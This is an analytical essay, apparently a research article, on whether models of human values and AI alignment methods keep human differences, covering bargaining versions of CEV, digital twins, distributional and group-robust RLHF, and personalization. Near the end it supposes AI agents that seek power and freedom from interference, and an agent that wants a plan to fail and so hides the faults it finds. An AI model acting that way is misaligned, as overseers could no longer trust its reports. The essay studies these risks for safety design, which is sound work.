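Bioethicists have discussed a version of the modeller's problem in which drugs or genetic technologies change the traits of real people. In *Cognitive Diversity and Moral Enhancement* (2015), Gyngell and Easteal think that cognitive enhancement would more plausibly make people more different than more alike, if governments left them free to choose. Some people would improve their concentration, others would improve their creativity, and some would refuse any enhancement.

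The same treatment can also affect people differently. Drugs that mimic dopamine help people with poor working memory more than people with good working memory, which narrows the gap between them. Caffeine speeds up some people's reactions much more than others', depending on their genes. If some of the fastest people respond well to it and some of the slowest don't, the gap between them widens.

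Gyngell and Easteal imagine a treatment that raises everyone's IQ but leads them all to approach problems in the same way. The population might become worse at solving problems together, even though each person would be better at solving them alone. An idealized human model could have the same flaw if it makes every simulated person better informed and more logical by giving them all the same way of reasoning.

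They are more hopeful about moral enhancement, which means using technology to make people behave better. People find it hard to empathize and work with those who are very unlike them, so a treatment that increased empathy might help a varied population cooperate and benefit more from its variety. Schaefer, in *Direct vs. Indirect Moral Enhancement*, warns that a programme that gave large numbers of people particular moral beliefs or motives would threaten the moral disagreement that a society needs. An indirect programme would try to improve how people reason and leave the conclusions to them. Even this is not neutral, because somebody has to decide what good moral reasoning is.

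Anomaly and colleagues consider what would happen if parents could choose their children's traits. Extraverts tend to have better relationships and less depression, so most parents who cared about their child's happiness might choose extraversion. But a society also needs people who work well alone. Anomaly and colleagues give the example of Apple, which needed both Steve Wozniak, an introverted engineer, and Steve Jobs, an extraverted showman.

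Suppose that extraversion benefits a child by 1 unit, but each additional extravert in a town with 100 children makes every child 0.03 units worse off, because fewer people are left to do solitary work. A family that chooses extraversion gives its own child a net gain of 0.97 units. If all 100 families do the same, each child gains 1 unit and loses 3, so every child ends up 2 units worse off even though each family's choice benefited its own child.

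A modeller who corrects people separately might correctly judge that each introvert would be happier as an extravert, yet the resulting population could be worse at discovering what is worth wanting. Theories that idealize each person alone, such as Brandt's, give the modeller no way to notice this.

Compassion creates the opposite conflict. Anomaly and colleagues suppose that a world of very compassionate people would be best for everyone, since people could trust each other. But a selfish child would do well there by exploiting that trust, as hawks do among doves. Parents who cared only about their own child might therefore choose selfishness, and if all of them did, the trust would disappear.

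Anomaly and colleagues see no reason to think that natural selection produced the ideal amount of variety in temperament. They also caution that people with radically different values find it hard to trust each other and act together. They would leave most choices about children's traits to parents, partly because scarcity may correct an imbalance. If introverts became rare, their skills would be in demand and more parents would want introverted children. A simulated population has no such correction unless the modeller builds one in.

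### How 1% could hold everyone else to ransom

Some people want others to suffer, and including them in a model of human values can be dangerous even if they are very rare. Thomas Cederborg (2023), in *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV*, shows how this could happen in a version of CEV that settles disagreements through a parliament. Each person has a delegate who bargains for them. To encourage compromise, the delegates must bargain as if one randomly drawn vote would decide everything.

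Suppose that 99 people in 100 want a good future, worth 1 to each of them. The hundredth wants to torment the rest, which would be worth −100 to each. If the bargaining fails, an ordinary person's expected value is 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100, or −0.01. She would do better to accept a deal that gives the hundredth person everything and leaves her with nothing, which is worth 0. If the torment were worth −1,000, her expected value would be −9.01, so she would even accept a lesser punishment worth −9.

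The hundredth person's delegate represents him honestly, and he gets so much because harm on this scale can far outweigh any good. In a 2023 note on Arbital, Yudkowsky accepted the objection and agreed that bargaining should not start from a random dictator. But Cederborg points out that simply dropping the random vote would let any solid majority do whatever it liked to everyone else.

Cederborg proposes excluding some preferences rather than excluding cruel people altogether. If someone has a preference about Steve, the AI should count it only if it expresses concern for Steve's wellbeing or if Steve approves of its being counted. The same rule protects everyone, and the AI would still count a cruel man's preferences about music, parks and his own life.

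This is a better solution than deleting a type of person, because it targets what makes cruelty dangerous and doesn't require diagnosing anyone. It would protect Ruth from people who wanted to frighten her for fun, but it might not protect her from people who wanted to cure her anxiety. If most people sincerely thought she would be happier without it, their preference would count as concern for her wellbeing, and the AI could take it into account without her approval. Ruth would be safer if the AI needed her approval before considering any preference about altering her mind or personality.

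### Malevolent people and power

Cruel people can also do great harm without any flaw in a bargaining rule. In *Reducing Long-Term Risks from Malevolent Actors* (2020), David Althaus and Tobias Baumann warn about people who combine traits such as psychopathy, narcissism, manipulativeness and sadism. Their examples include Hitler, Stalin and Mao. They fear that future technology could give such a person much greater and more lasting control, and recommend research into hard-to-fake tests of malevolence.

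Malevolent people may be more common among the powerful than in the population. If 1% of people are malevolent and each is ten times as likely as anyone else to gain power, about 9% of powerful people will be malevolent (0.1/1.09). Dictators are hard to diagnose from historical records, and many things besides malevolence help bring them to power. But the argument depends only on a few malevolent people seeking power and sometimes getting it.

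Savulescu and Ingmar Persson had argued for moral enhancement on similar grounds. They reasoned that even if only a tiny fraction of humanity wanted to use weapons of mass destruction, a large population would include some of those people. Gyngell and Easteal cite the philosopher John Harris's reply that moral enhancement would then have to reach every person. They add that giving a treatment to everyone is nearly impossible, as the history of vaccines shows.

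A modeller doesn't have this difficulty, because he can delete every malevolent person from a simulation. But a simulated population that had never met one might see little need for audits, locks or limits on power, and its advice could be disastrous for real people. The trusting players in Dean's account of moral types depend on wary ones for the same reason. The modeller should therefore give no weight to anyone's wish to hurt others, but make sure the simulated people know that some real people have such wishes.

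### Flaws and aspirations

The case for leaving things out of idealized human models covers much more than cruelty. In *Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws*, Kazeev and Phan (2026) argue that many widely shared values harm the societies that hold them. About 30% of adults worldwide believe that raising a child properly requires physical punishment. In several Middle Eastern countries, most people say that people commonly get jobs through personal connections. An AI that reflected local values would help people continue these practices.

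Kazeev and Phan propose a "floor" that no population's preferences can override. An AI should aim to be competent at solving people's problems, and it should do so accurately, honestly and within the law. Above this floor, it should adapt to people's differences. A difference in values qualifies if neither side is plainly wrong by some external standard and an AI could serve either side without breaking the floor's rules.

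They write about cultural and political values, but we can apply their standard to temperament. Ruth's refusal to gamble passes because no external fact makes £4 too little to protect. Her belief that dogs attack 10% of the people they meet fails if the true figure is 1%. We can therefore separate her caution from her mistake about dogs without deciding whether she has a disorder.

However, the floor excludes less than Kazeev and Phan want it to. They report that parents in more than 130 jurisdictions may legally hit their children, so a rule against breaking the law permits it there. They can reply that physical punishment is incompetent parenting because it damages children's health, but that is a reason against it only for a parent who wants a healthy child more than an obedient one. The floor would also need a moral principle to rule out cruelty that is lawful, honest and effective.

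### Does an evolutionary origin discredit a value?

Another way to separate values worth keeping from flaws is to ask where they came from. Dale and Saad explain debunking arguments with the example of a pill designed to make you believe that baobab trees are native to Australia. If you learn that someone gave you this pill, your belief might still be true, but you no longer have a good reason to hold it. Similarly, if natural selection gave people certain values because those values spread genes, and not because they were correct, people may have no good reason to trust them.

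If this argument works against every value, a modeller can't use it to decide whom to correct. Selection shaped the neighbour's boldness as much as Ruth's caution, and parents' love for their children too. Narrower arguments are more useful. Dale and Saad consider people whose preferences rest entirely on hostility to outsiders. If evolution produced that hostility for reasons unrelated to what outsiders deserve, designers might leave those preferences out. But the same reasoning can count against excluding someone. If people dismiss an autistic man's wishes because evolution made them wary of unfamiliar manners, the argument discredits their dismissal rather than his wishes.

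The comparison with the pill also assumes that Ruth could be wrong about a fact, as someone could be about whether baobabs are native to Australia. But if she simply cares more about keeping £4 than about winning £10, it is hard to say what fact she has missed. She might reconsider her caution if she learned that it helped her ancestors survive, or that she picked it up from her mother, but she could reasonably decide to keep it.

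Dale and Saad think an AI should err towards changing its values too little in response to these arguments. If it keeps a bad value, people can correct it later, but if it wrongly drops a good one, such as concern for human life, there may be nobody left to correct it. They suggest giving power to a parliament of AI systems that think differently from one another. The parliament could act only when most or all of its members agreed.

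This proposal depends on variety. Suppose that three systems must all approve an action, and each has a 10% chance of falling for a bad argument. If they think alike and always make the same mistakes, the parliament has a 10% chance of approving a harmful action. If their mistakes are independent, the chance is 0.1%. But the parliament then also blocks more good actions. If each system would approve a good action 90% of the time, all three would approve it only 73% of the time. Dale and Saad accept that the approach suits only situations in which it is safe to do nothing for a while.

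### Two tests for changing a trait

People who want to keep the present variety may simply be attached to what they are used to. Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord designed a check for this in *The Reversal Test* (2006). If someone thinks it would be bad either to reduce something or to increase it, they need to explain why the present amount happens to be about right. If they can't, we should suspect them of status quo bias.

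*The Wisdom of Nature* (2009), by Bostrom and Anders Sandberg, poses a different challenge to people who want to change a trait. If the change would be an improvement, why hasn't evolution already made it? Bostrom and Sandberg accept three kinds of answer. Conditions may have changed since the trait evolved, evolution may have selected for reproduction when we want something else, or the change may have been beyond what natural selection could reach. If none of these applies, the trait may have a benefit nobody has noticed.

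#### High anxiety

Someone who objects to removing the ten cautious people from a group of 100 should be able to say whether 20 would be better. One possible reason to stop near ten is that each additional lookout helps less than the last. Suppose each cautious person has an independent 20% chance of noticing an approaching flood, and nobody else ever notices. The chance that at least one person raises the alarm is 89% with ten cautious people and 99% with 20. If a warning does 100 units of good and each cautious person's anxiety does 2 units of harm, the net benefit is 69 units with ten cautious people, 59 with 20 and zero with none, and it is highest with 11.

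A defender of the present mix of traits could use an argument like this to pass the reversal test, but nobody has measured the quantities it depends on. The calculation also weighs Ruth's sleepless nights against her neighbours' safety as if the same person experienced both. If the village could buy a flood alarm, it would have no good reason to want her to be anxious for its safety.

Evolution's failure to make people calmer is easy to explain. Most people no longer live among predators, and selection favours traits that spread genes, even if they make people more anxious than is good for them. Mutations may also have made some people more anxious than selection would favour. A modeller can therefore defend reducing anxiety, at least for someone who wants less of it. The case is weaker for removing it from a whole simulated population that will advise on new and dangerous technologies, because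 these also change the conditions people face, and it isn't clear that the change favours calm people.

#### Low empathy

Few people would want more psychopaths, and few would object to having fewer. Someone who holds both views passes the reversal test easily, since they aren't defending the present number. They can also answer the evolutionary challenge, which is to explain why evolution hasn't already made psychopathy rarer if that would be an improvement. If psychopathy persists because it helps some people reproduce at others' expense, then evolution favored a trait that we have reason not to want. If it persists because of mutations, then natural selection couldn't make it rarer.

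But Anomaly and colleagues distinguish understanding what other people feel from caring about it, and "low empathy" can refer to a lack of either. Psychopaths are good at understanding other people's feelings but don't care about them, while some researchers think most autistic people have difficulty only with understanding. A modeller who removed everyone with a low score on a general empathy test might remove Daniel, who can't always tell when a host is bored but would be upset to learn he had hurt her.

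More empathy isn't always better either. Anomaly and colleagues cite genetic research linking very high levels of caring empathy to a greater risk of anorexia, bipolar disorder and schizophrenia. The tests therefore support removing the wish to exploit people, but not maximizing everyone's empathy.

#### Strict rule-following

A defender of variety can argue that groups need some people who enforce rules and some who break them. Enforcers are needed because enforcement takes time and loses them friends, while everyone else shares the benefit. Groups also need rule-breakers because some rules are unjust. Anomaly and colleagues describe "scrupulosity", an extreme in which someone tries to punish every minor breach and makes both themselves and the group miserable. These reasons favour a mixture, but we can't tell from them whether the present mixture is the right one.

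All three of Bostrom and Sandberg's answers could apply. People now live under thousands of written rules, many of them trivial, while their ancestors had a few customs and knew everyone who enforced them. A habit of punishing rule-breakers could also have spread because it won allies for people who had it, whether or not the rules were fair. And genes may not easily supply more than a general inclination towards strictness, since they can't specify which rules will deserve obedience in a future society.

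A modeller could be more precise and try to keep Daniel's refusal to take money that helps a cruel organization, while removing his distress when someone parks slightly over a line. This would be an improvement if the two are separate. But if Daniel refuses the money because he can't bear to break any rule, a model of him that is relaxed about parking may also take the £10.

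## Can alignment methods keep differences between people?

To keep Daniel's refusal but drop his distress about parking, a modeller needs a model of Daniel, not of autistic men in general. The most direct approach is a digital twin, a language model given data about one real person so that it can answer questions as that person would. If digital twins worked well, a developer could consult Ruth's twin and her neighbour's twin separately instead of averaging the two people.

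### How well do digital twins tell people apart?

In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) made a digital twin of each person by giving a language model that person's answers to more than 500 questions about personality, abilities and economic preferences. The people and their twins then took part in 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, all fixed in advance. The average correlation between the twins' answers and the people's was about 0.20. A correlation of that size puts two randomly chosen people in the right order about 56% of the time. Twins given only 14 demographic facts, such as age and income, had an average correlation of 0.145.

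The twins look better on a measure of how close each answer came to the person's own. They scored 75%, but a model given no information about the person scored 73%, and random answers scored 63%. The twins' answers varied less than the people's did on 154 of the 164 outcomes. The twins were also less accurate for people with little education, low incomes or strong political views.

*Item-Mean Surrogates* (Ahn, Mao and Lee, 2026) tested whether correlations are low only because people answer erratically, which would limit how well any twin could do. It used people who had answered the same questions twice, about four weeks apart, and measured how far each person departed from the average answer to each question. About 61% of the variation in these departures was stable. Most of the stable part was specific to the question, like a liking for jazz or a dislike of coriander. The twins recovered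 about a tenth of this question-specific part, while people's own earlier answers to the same questions recovered 58%.

In all four datasets that Ahn and colleagues examined, predicting the average answer for everyone was more accurate than using a language model. If most people choose 4, 5 or 6 on a seven-point scale, guessing 5 for everyone is usually close, but it doesn't identify who chose 4.

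Further training on human answers brought the spread of the twins' answers closer to the human spread but did not make individual twins more accurate. In one dataset, the typical spread rose from 63% of the human spread to 93%, but the twins recovered less than half as much of the question-specific differences as before. A simulated population could therefore contain the right number of cautious people and still get individuals wrong, for example by having Ruth's twin take the gamble.

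*When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (Wang, Hunt and colleagues, 2026) found the same gap in 12 behavioural experiments. One experiment measured how the wording of a choice affects people's decisions. The twins showed an effect of roughly the right size, but once the average effect was removed, the correlation between individual twins and their humans was 0.003. The median correlation across the experiments was 0.028. In an easier test of how Democrats and Republicans see each other, where knowing someone's party should help a great deal, the best model's correlation was still only 0.22. Newer models were better at reproducing averages but only modestly better, or slightly worse, at telling people apart.

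A study of trust in health care supports the same conclusion, but with weaker evidence. Wu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Human-Likeness of LLM-Driven Digital Twins*, gave a ten-item questionnaire to 500 digital twins, whose answers clustered closely on every item. On whether medical records stay private, the standard deviation was 0.32 for the twins and 1.18 for humans. The human answers came from 400 Philadelphia jurors in a study published in 2004, not from the people the twins represented, so some of the difference may be due to when and where the jurors were surveyed.

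### Simulated patients and unusual people

Digital twins can be least accurate for people who are far from average. In *Large Language Models as Digital Twins*, Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues (2026) asked several older models to read the Facebook posts of 125 people and fill in a Big Five personality questionnaire for each. On a five-point scale, GPT-4's average error for openness was 0.2 for the most open quarter of people, 0.4 for the middle half and 1.1 for the least open quarter. When the researchers supplied the true Big Five scores, most models' answers still drifted towards the middle for people at one end of the scale or the other. GPT-4 was the main exception, especially for extraversion and neuroticism.

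Simulated psychiatric patients are even more uniform. On a standard depression questionnaire, one patient can score 15 by having five symptoms nearly every day and four not at all, while another can score 15 by having all nine at a moderate level. *The Average Patient* (2026) compared 17 language models with real people who had the same total scores. Among people with high totals, 47% to 62% reported all of the first eight symptoms, while the models reported all eight in at least 99% of their responses. Across eight questionnaires, simulated patients varied 1.5 to 11 times less than real respondents.

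The models varied too little partly because their instructions gave them little information. An instruction that names one of four severities can distinguish only four kinds of patient, and any further variety has to come from chance. But people do better with equally little information. When researchers told students to fake the after-effects of an injury for money, the students answered "not at all" 0.90 times as often as injured students with the same total scores. No model's ratio was above 0.37. Giving the model a real patient's symptom profile to put into words restored between half and two thirds of the missing variation in interviews. Without such profiles, a modeller who asks a thousand simulated depressed people what they value will mostly get one imaginary patient's answers repeated.

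Few tests involve real people with neurodevelopmental traits. In *Large Language Models as simulative agents for neurodivergent adult psychometric profiles*, Chiappone, Marocco and Milano (2026) interviewed 26 Italian adults in writing and had two models answer four ADHD and autism questionnaires in the role of each adult. The models did much better than random answers overall, but on two of the questionnaires their errors were larger for the 11 people with the strongest traits. On a scale from 1 to 4, GPT-4o's average error on hyperactivity was 0.90 for those people and 0.29 for the others. GPT-4o did no better than chance on attention to detail, one of the strengths researchers most often credit to autistic people.

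Random answers are also a weak baseline, as Peng and colleagues' figures show, and Chiappone and colleagues did not compare the models with guessing that everyone is average. People with mild traits may not be easy to simulate either. *LLM-Based Educational Simulation* (2026) found that simulated students with moderate ADHD were less consistent than those with mild or severe forms. None of these studies tested the strongest models of late 2026, which may do better.

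### An option that is good for 95% of people

Suppose a developer knows what everyone wants and must choose between two policies for an AI system. Policy A is worth +1 to 95% of people and −10 to the other 5%. Policy B is worth 0.3 to everyone. The average for A is 0.95 × 1 − 0.05 × 10, or 0.45, which is higher than B's 0.3, so a developer who maximizes the average chooses A. A developer who protects the worst-off chooses B, because the worst result is 0.3 under B and −10 under A.

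Ordinary RLHF would also choose A, because pooled comparisons don't record how badly A treats the 5%.

The 2023 method of Siththaranjan and colleagues learns a distribution of rewards, so it keeps at least some information about the 5%. The developer can then decide how to handle answers whose scores vary widely. The researchers used the method against jailbreaks, prompts that trick a chatbot into helping with something harmful. A harmful answer may score well for helpfulness and very badly for safety, so a system that avoids answers with widely varying scores avoids many harmful ones.

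In the example, the developer might subtract half the standard deviation from each average. A then scores −0.75 and B keeps its 0.3, so B wins. But this also penalizes options that a few people love. Suppose option C gives 95% of people 0.3 and the other 5% +10. Nobody is worse off under C than under B, yet C scores −0.27 and loses. A chatbot trained this way could become bland, because it would learn to prefer answers that nobody minds. Judging each option by a low percentile avoids this problem but can miss a small group that is badly off. If the developer uses the tenth percentile, the score ignores the 5% who are unhappy with A, and A wins again.

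Distributions also don't show who holds which preference. The developer learns that some people hate A but not that Ruth is one of them. *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* (2026) argues for separating groups of preferences during reward model training. Its experiments use controlled data and fixed groups, and don't test a finished chatbot.

### Protecting the worst-off group

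Two methods from 2024 prioritize the group that a system serves worst. MaxMin-RLHF, by Chakraborty and colleagues, trains the system to maximize that group's reward. Group Robust Preference Optimization, by Ramesh and colleagues, gives the system each user's group and trains it to reduce the largest error for any group.

Both methods protect groups, so the result depends on how the developer divides people. If the 5% who hate A are all in one group, that group gets −10 from A and the method picks B. If the developer instead divides people into north and south, and 5% of each region hates A, both regions get an average of 0.45 from A and 0.3 from B. The method then picks A, even though the people who hate it still get −10. Most datasets record where people live but not how anxious they are.

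Comparing groups by how much they gain causes trouble when some people gain little from any assistant. Suppose severely depressed users can gain at most 1 from an assistant and other users at most 10. One design gives the depressed users 0.9 and the others 3, while a second gives the depressed users 0.5 and the others 9. Choosing the design with the highest minimum gain favours the first, although it gives the other users less than a third of what they could have had. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (2026) measures each group against the best that it could get. By that standard, the first design delivers 90% and 30% and the second delivers 50% and 90%, so the second is better because its lowest share is higher.

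*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) says that MaxMin-RLHF and personalization make the rule for combining preferences more explicit, but that some work in this area is not settled practice.

### When the minority resents other people's gains

Protecting the worst-off looks less attractive if the 5% would gain from B themselves and dislike it only because others gain too. Suppose each of them loses 10 units to resentment for every unit the majority gains. To each of them, B is then worth 0.3 − 10 × 0.3, or −2.7, and A is worth −10 − 10 × 1, or −20. Doing nothing is worth 0 to everyone.

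The developer who protects the worst-off now does nothing, so the majority and the resentful people all miss out on the 0.3 that B would have given them. If doing nothing were impossible and the only alternative to B were to take 1 unit from each person in the majority, this developer would take it, because a worst result of −1 is better than −2.7. Averaging handles this case better. With the resentment included, B averages 0.15 and A averages −0.05, so the developer who averages chooses B.

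The rule gives power to whoever would suffer most from other people's happiness, as in the extortion problem that Cederborg found in a version of CEV. His proposed filter on hostile preferences about other people would help here too, because B would again be worth 0.3 to everyone and protecting the worst-off would mean choosing it.

To apply the filter, a developer has to know why people dislike B, but can't tell this from their ratings alone. The developer could hold a person's own payoff fixed, vary what others receive, and see whether the rating changes. But it can change for reasons other than spite. Daniel turns down £10 because a cruel organization would benefit, so his rating also depends on someone else's gain. A filter that discarded every preference of this kind would discard his objection to cruelty along with other people's malice.

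People who expect the system to protect the worst-off also have a reason to lie and report −100. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) studies rules that don't reward lying, with random dictatorship as its main example. Under this rule, the system draws one person at random and follows that person's ranking, so a false ranking can only hurt the person who gave it. But in the original example, it would choose A 95% of the time.

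### Choosing a jury

A developer can also decide openly whose judgment counts. In *Jury Learning* (2022), Mitchell Gordon and colleagues trained a model to predict how each individual annotator would label a comment. The developer then specifies a jury, such as one where half the members belong to a group that often faces online abuse, and the system predicts that jury's verdict. When people who work on moderation chose their own juries, 14% of the verdicts changed.

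Jurors drawn at random would seldom protect the 5%. A jury of 12 has a 54% chance of including none of them (0.95¹²). Reserving three seats for them guarantees they take part, but they would still lose a vote between A and B by nine to three. The developer has to choose a voting rule as well as a jury, and a rule that lets three jurors block a decision also lets three resentful jurors block one.

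A jury model has one advantage over a digital twin, which is that it learns from each annotator's own labels on similar material. Ahn and colleagues' results suggest that answers to the same questions are far more informative than a general profile. But a jury model still needs enough labels from unusual people. *Who Should We Listen to More?* (2026) applies the same sort of welfare calculation to collecting feedback. Suppose a system predicts preferences with a quality of 0.9 for one group and 0.5 for another of equal size, and the next batch of ratings could raise either the first score to 0.95 or the second to 0.54. Maximizing the total favours collecting more ratings from the first group, while maximizing the lower score or the product of the two favours the second.

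### One model for each person

When people can have different things, personalization avoids the vote between A and B. If the 95% get A and the 5% get B, the average is 0.965, which is higher than if everyone got the same option, and nobody gets less than 0.3. Gârbacea (2026) supports this approach in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, arguing that an averaged reward describes a user who may not exist. A developer can personalize a model by storing a short numerical summary of each user, training a small set of extra weights for each one, or putting the user's history into the prompt. Gârbacea cites gains of 15–30% over unpersonalized models on LaMP, a personalization benchmark.

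Many requests have no single best answer. In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) had three Malaysians judge each of three answers to 107 prompts about local life. For 79% of the prompts, at least two answers were acceptable to a majority. A personalized assistant could choose among those answers to suit the user, whereas training on a single winner discards the others.

Gârbacea acknowledges that personalization could trap people in filter bubbles, lock in their present values or help a company manipulate them, and proposes limiting it with safety rules that apply to everyone. Lock-in is especially dangerous for traits that people don't endorse. An assistant that learned from Ruth's behaviour might stop mentioning invitations that involve a train journey. She would then have fewer chances to find out that she could manage the journey, and each refusal would reinforce the assistant's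 model of her.

*Positive Alignment* (Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues, 2026) argues that users should decide what an assistant helps them become. Ruth could authorize hers to encourage her to travel, while someone else could tell theirs simply to follow instructions. This respects what people endorse better than copying their behaviour does. But it leaves out people who cannot state such a wish, and no form of personalization can settle a decision that everyone has to share.

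### Extrapolating each person before combining them

Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) would extrapolate each person before combining them, and the order matters. Suppose 5% of people value A at −10 and the rest value it at +1, but four-fifths of those who hate A are mistaken and would also value it at +1 if they knew the facts. Extrapolating first leaves 1% of people at −10 and raises A's average to 0.89. It also shows that the remaining 1% have a real objection. A developer who averages first gets a single model of a person who mildly likes A, and so has no strong objection to investigate.

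Nobody has built a system that does this for whole lives or whole populations. The orchard experiment by Blair and colleagues did something similar on a small scale, using a chatbot to help each person reconsider what "respectful" meant before the system learned their view. Scaling this up with digital twins would be premature, because a twin that can't predict Ruth's answer today is unlikely to predict her answer after a year of reflection. There would also be no real answer to check the prediction against.

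Peng and colleagues also found that the twins' answers drew on facts their humans didn't know and were more textbook-rational. An idealized Ruth is supposed to be better informed and more consistent than the real one, so a developer might mistake the language model's own habits for Ruth's considered values. The risk is greater because the twins' answers were closer to those of a model given no information about the person than to the person's own.

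### One character or many?

Developers also decide how much AI systems should differ from one another. Laukkonen and colleagues describe "character training", which gives a model lasting dispositions such as curiosity and honesty. When every copy has the same character, users know what to expect, and a tester who examines one copy learns something about all the others. With ten different characters, the tester must examine ten systems and also find out how they behave together.

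The disadvantage of using a single character is that every copy shares the same blind spots and pushes people in the same direction. Laukkonen and colleagues estimate that more than a billion people use AI systems directly each month. If one character served a billion people, and its reassuring manner led one in 1,000 of them to take a risk they would otherwise have avoided, a million more people would take that risk. Laukkonen and colleagues therefore favour letting communities adapt their systems and spreading oversight across many centres.

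A model's usual character can also show through when it is supposed to portray someone else. Peng and colleagues' twins were more trusting of other people than the humans they were modeled on, and more willing to let algorithms make hiring decisions. The researchers suggest the training text, RLHF and developers' hidden instructions as possible causes.

An honest, patient assistant can keep the same character and still give different people different advice. It could take the £4 for Ruth and gamble for her neighbour, as a good solicitor can act for both a cautious client and a bold one.

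Hernández-Espinosa, Abrahão and colleagues (2025) want AI systems to differ in their goals as well. *Neurodivergent Influenceability as a Contingent Solution to the AI Alignment Problem* proposes "agentic neurodivergence", meaning competing AI agents whose goals are unrelated or only partly overlap. The researchers argue from results in logic and computing that nobody can fully predict or control a sufficiently general system. They conclude that some misalignment is inevitable, so they would rather have many agents that keep each other in check than one that dominates.

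The lack of a general test for safe behaviour does not show that every capable system must be unsafe. Similarly, no method can tell for every possible program whether it will stop, but programmers routinely prove that particular programs do.

The safety argument, as with Dale and Saad's parliament of AI systems, is that independent agents are very unlikely to all go wrong at once. But if each of five agents has an independent 10% chance of becoming harmful, the chance that at least one does is 41%, so the plan works only if the other agents can stop a harmful one. The agents are also unlikely to be independent if developers train them on similar text with similar methods. Even agents with unrelated goals may all pursue money, computing power and freedom from interference, since these help with almost any goal. Independence is even less plausible if their goals partly overlap.

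Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues tested their idea by having chatbots debate questions such as how to stop people from exploiting nature, while a human or another AI tried to change the chatbots' positions. Open models expressed a wider range of views than proprietary models did. This shows that chatbots can disagree, but not that one agent could prevent another from doing harm.

### Does the case for human variety apply to machines?

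The word "neurodivergence" suggests that the case for preserving variety in human minds also supports creating variety in artificial ones. The speculative paper *Toward AI That Understands Self and Others* (Takahashi, 2026) describes human variety as "distributed error detection" because people notice different dangers and injustices. If this is why variety helps people, researchers can test whether it also helps machines.

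Researchers could hide 100 faults in a large engineering plan and ask different teams of AI agents to find them. Suppose the best agent finds 80. If its copies find the same 80, adding them achieves nothing. A weaker agent that finds 60 helps only if some of those are among the 20 that the best agent missed. If 15 are, the two agents together find 95. Researchers should also give the best agent the extra computing time that a second agent would use, since it might find the missing faults when told to look again from another angle. Unlike people, who can't change their temperament on request, a model may be able to imitate several ways of working.

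A good result would support making agents differ in what they notice, but not in their goals, because everyone in the test wants to find the faults. An agent that wanted the plan to fail might be the best at finding faults but have a strong reason not to report them.

Human variety is also worth preserving for reasons other than its usefulness. Ruth and her neighbour already differ, and each may care about keeping their own traits. Ruth's assistant should therefore respect the caution she endorses, even if it never helps anyone else notice a flood. A developer who creates a cautious AI agent has no such person's wishes to respect, unless AI agents turn out to have interests themselves, and can retire the agent if it never finds a fault the others missed.
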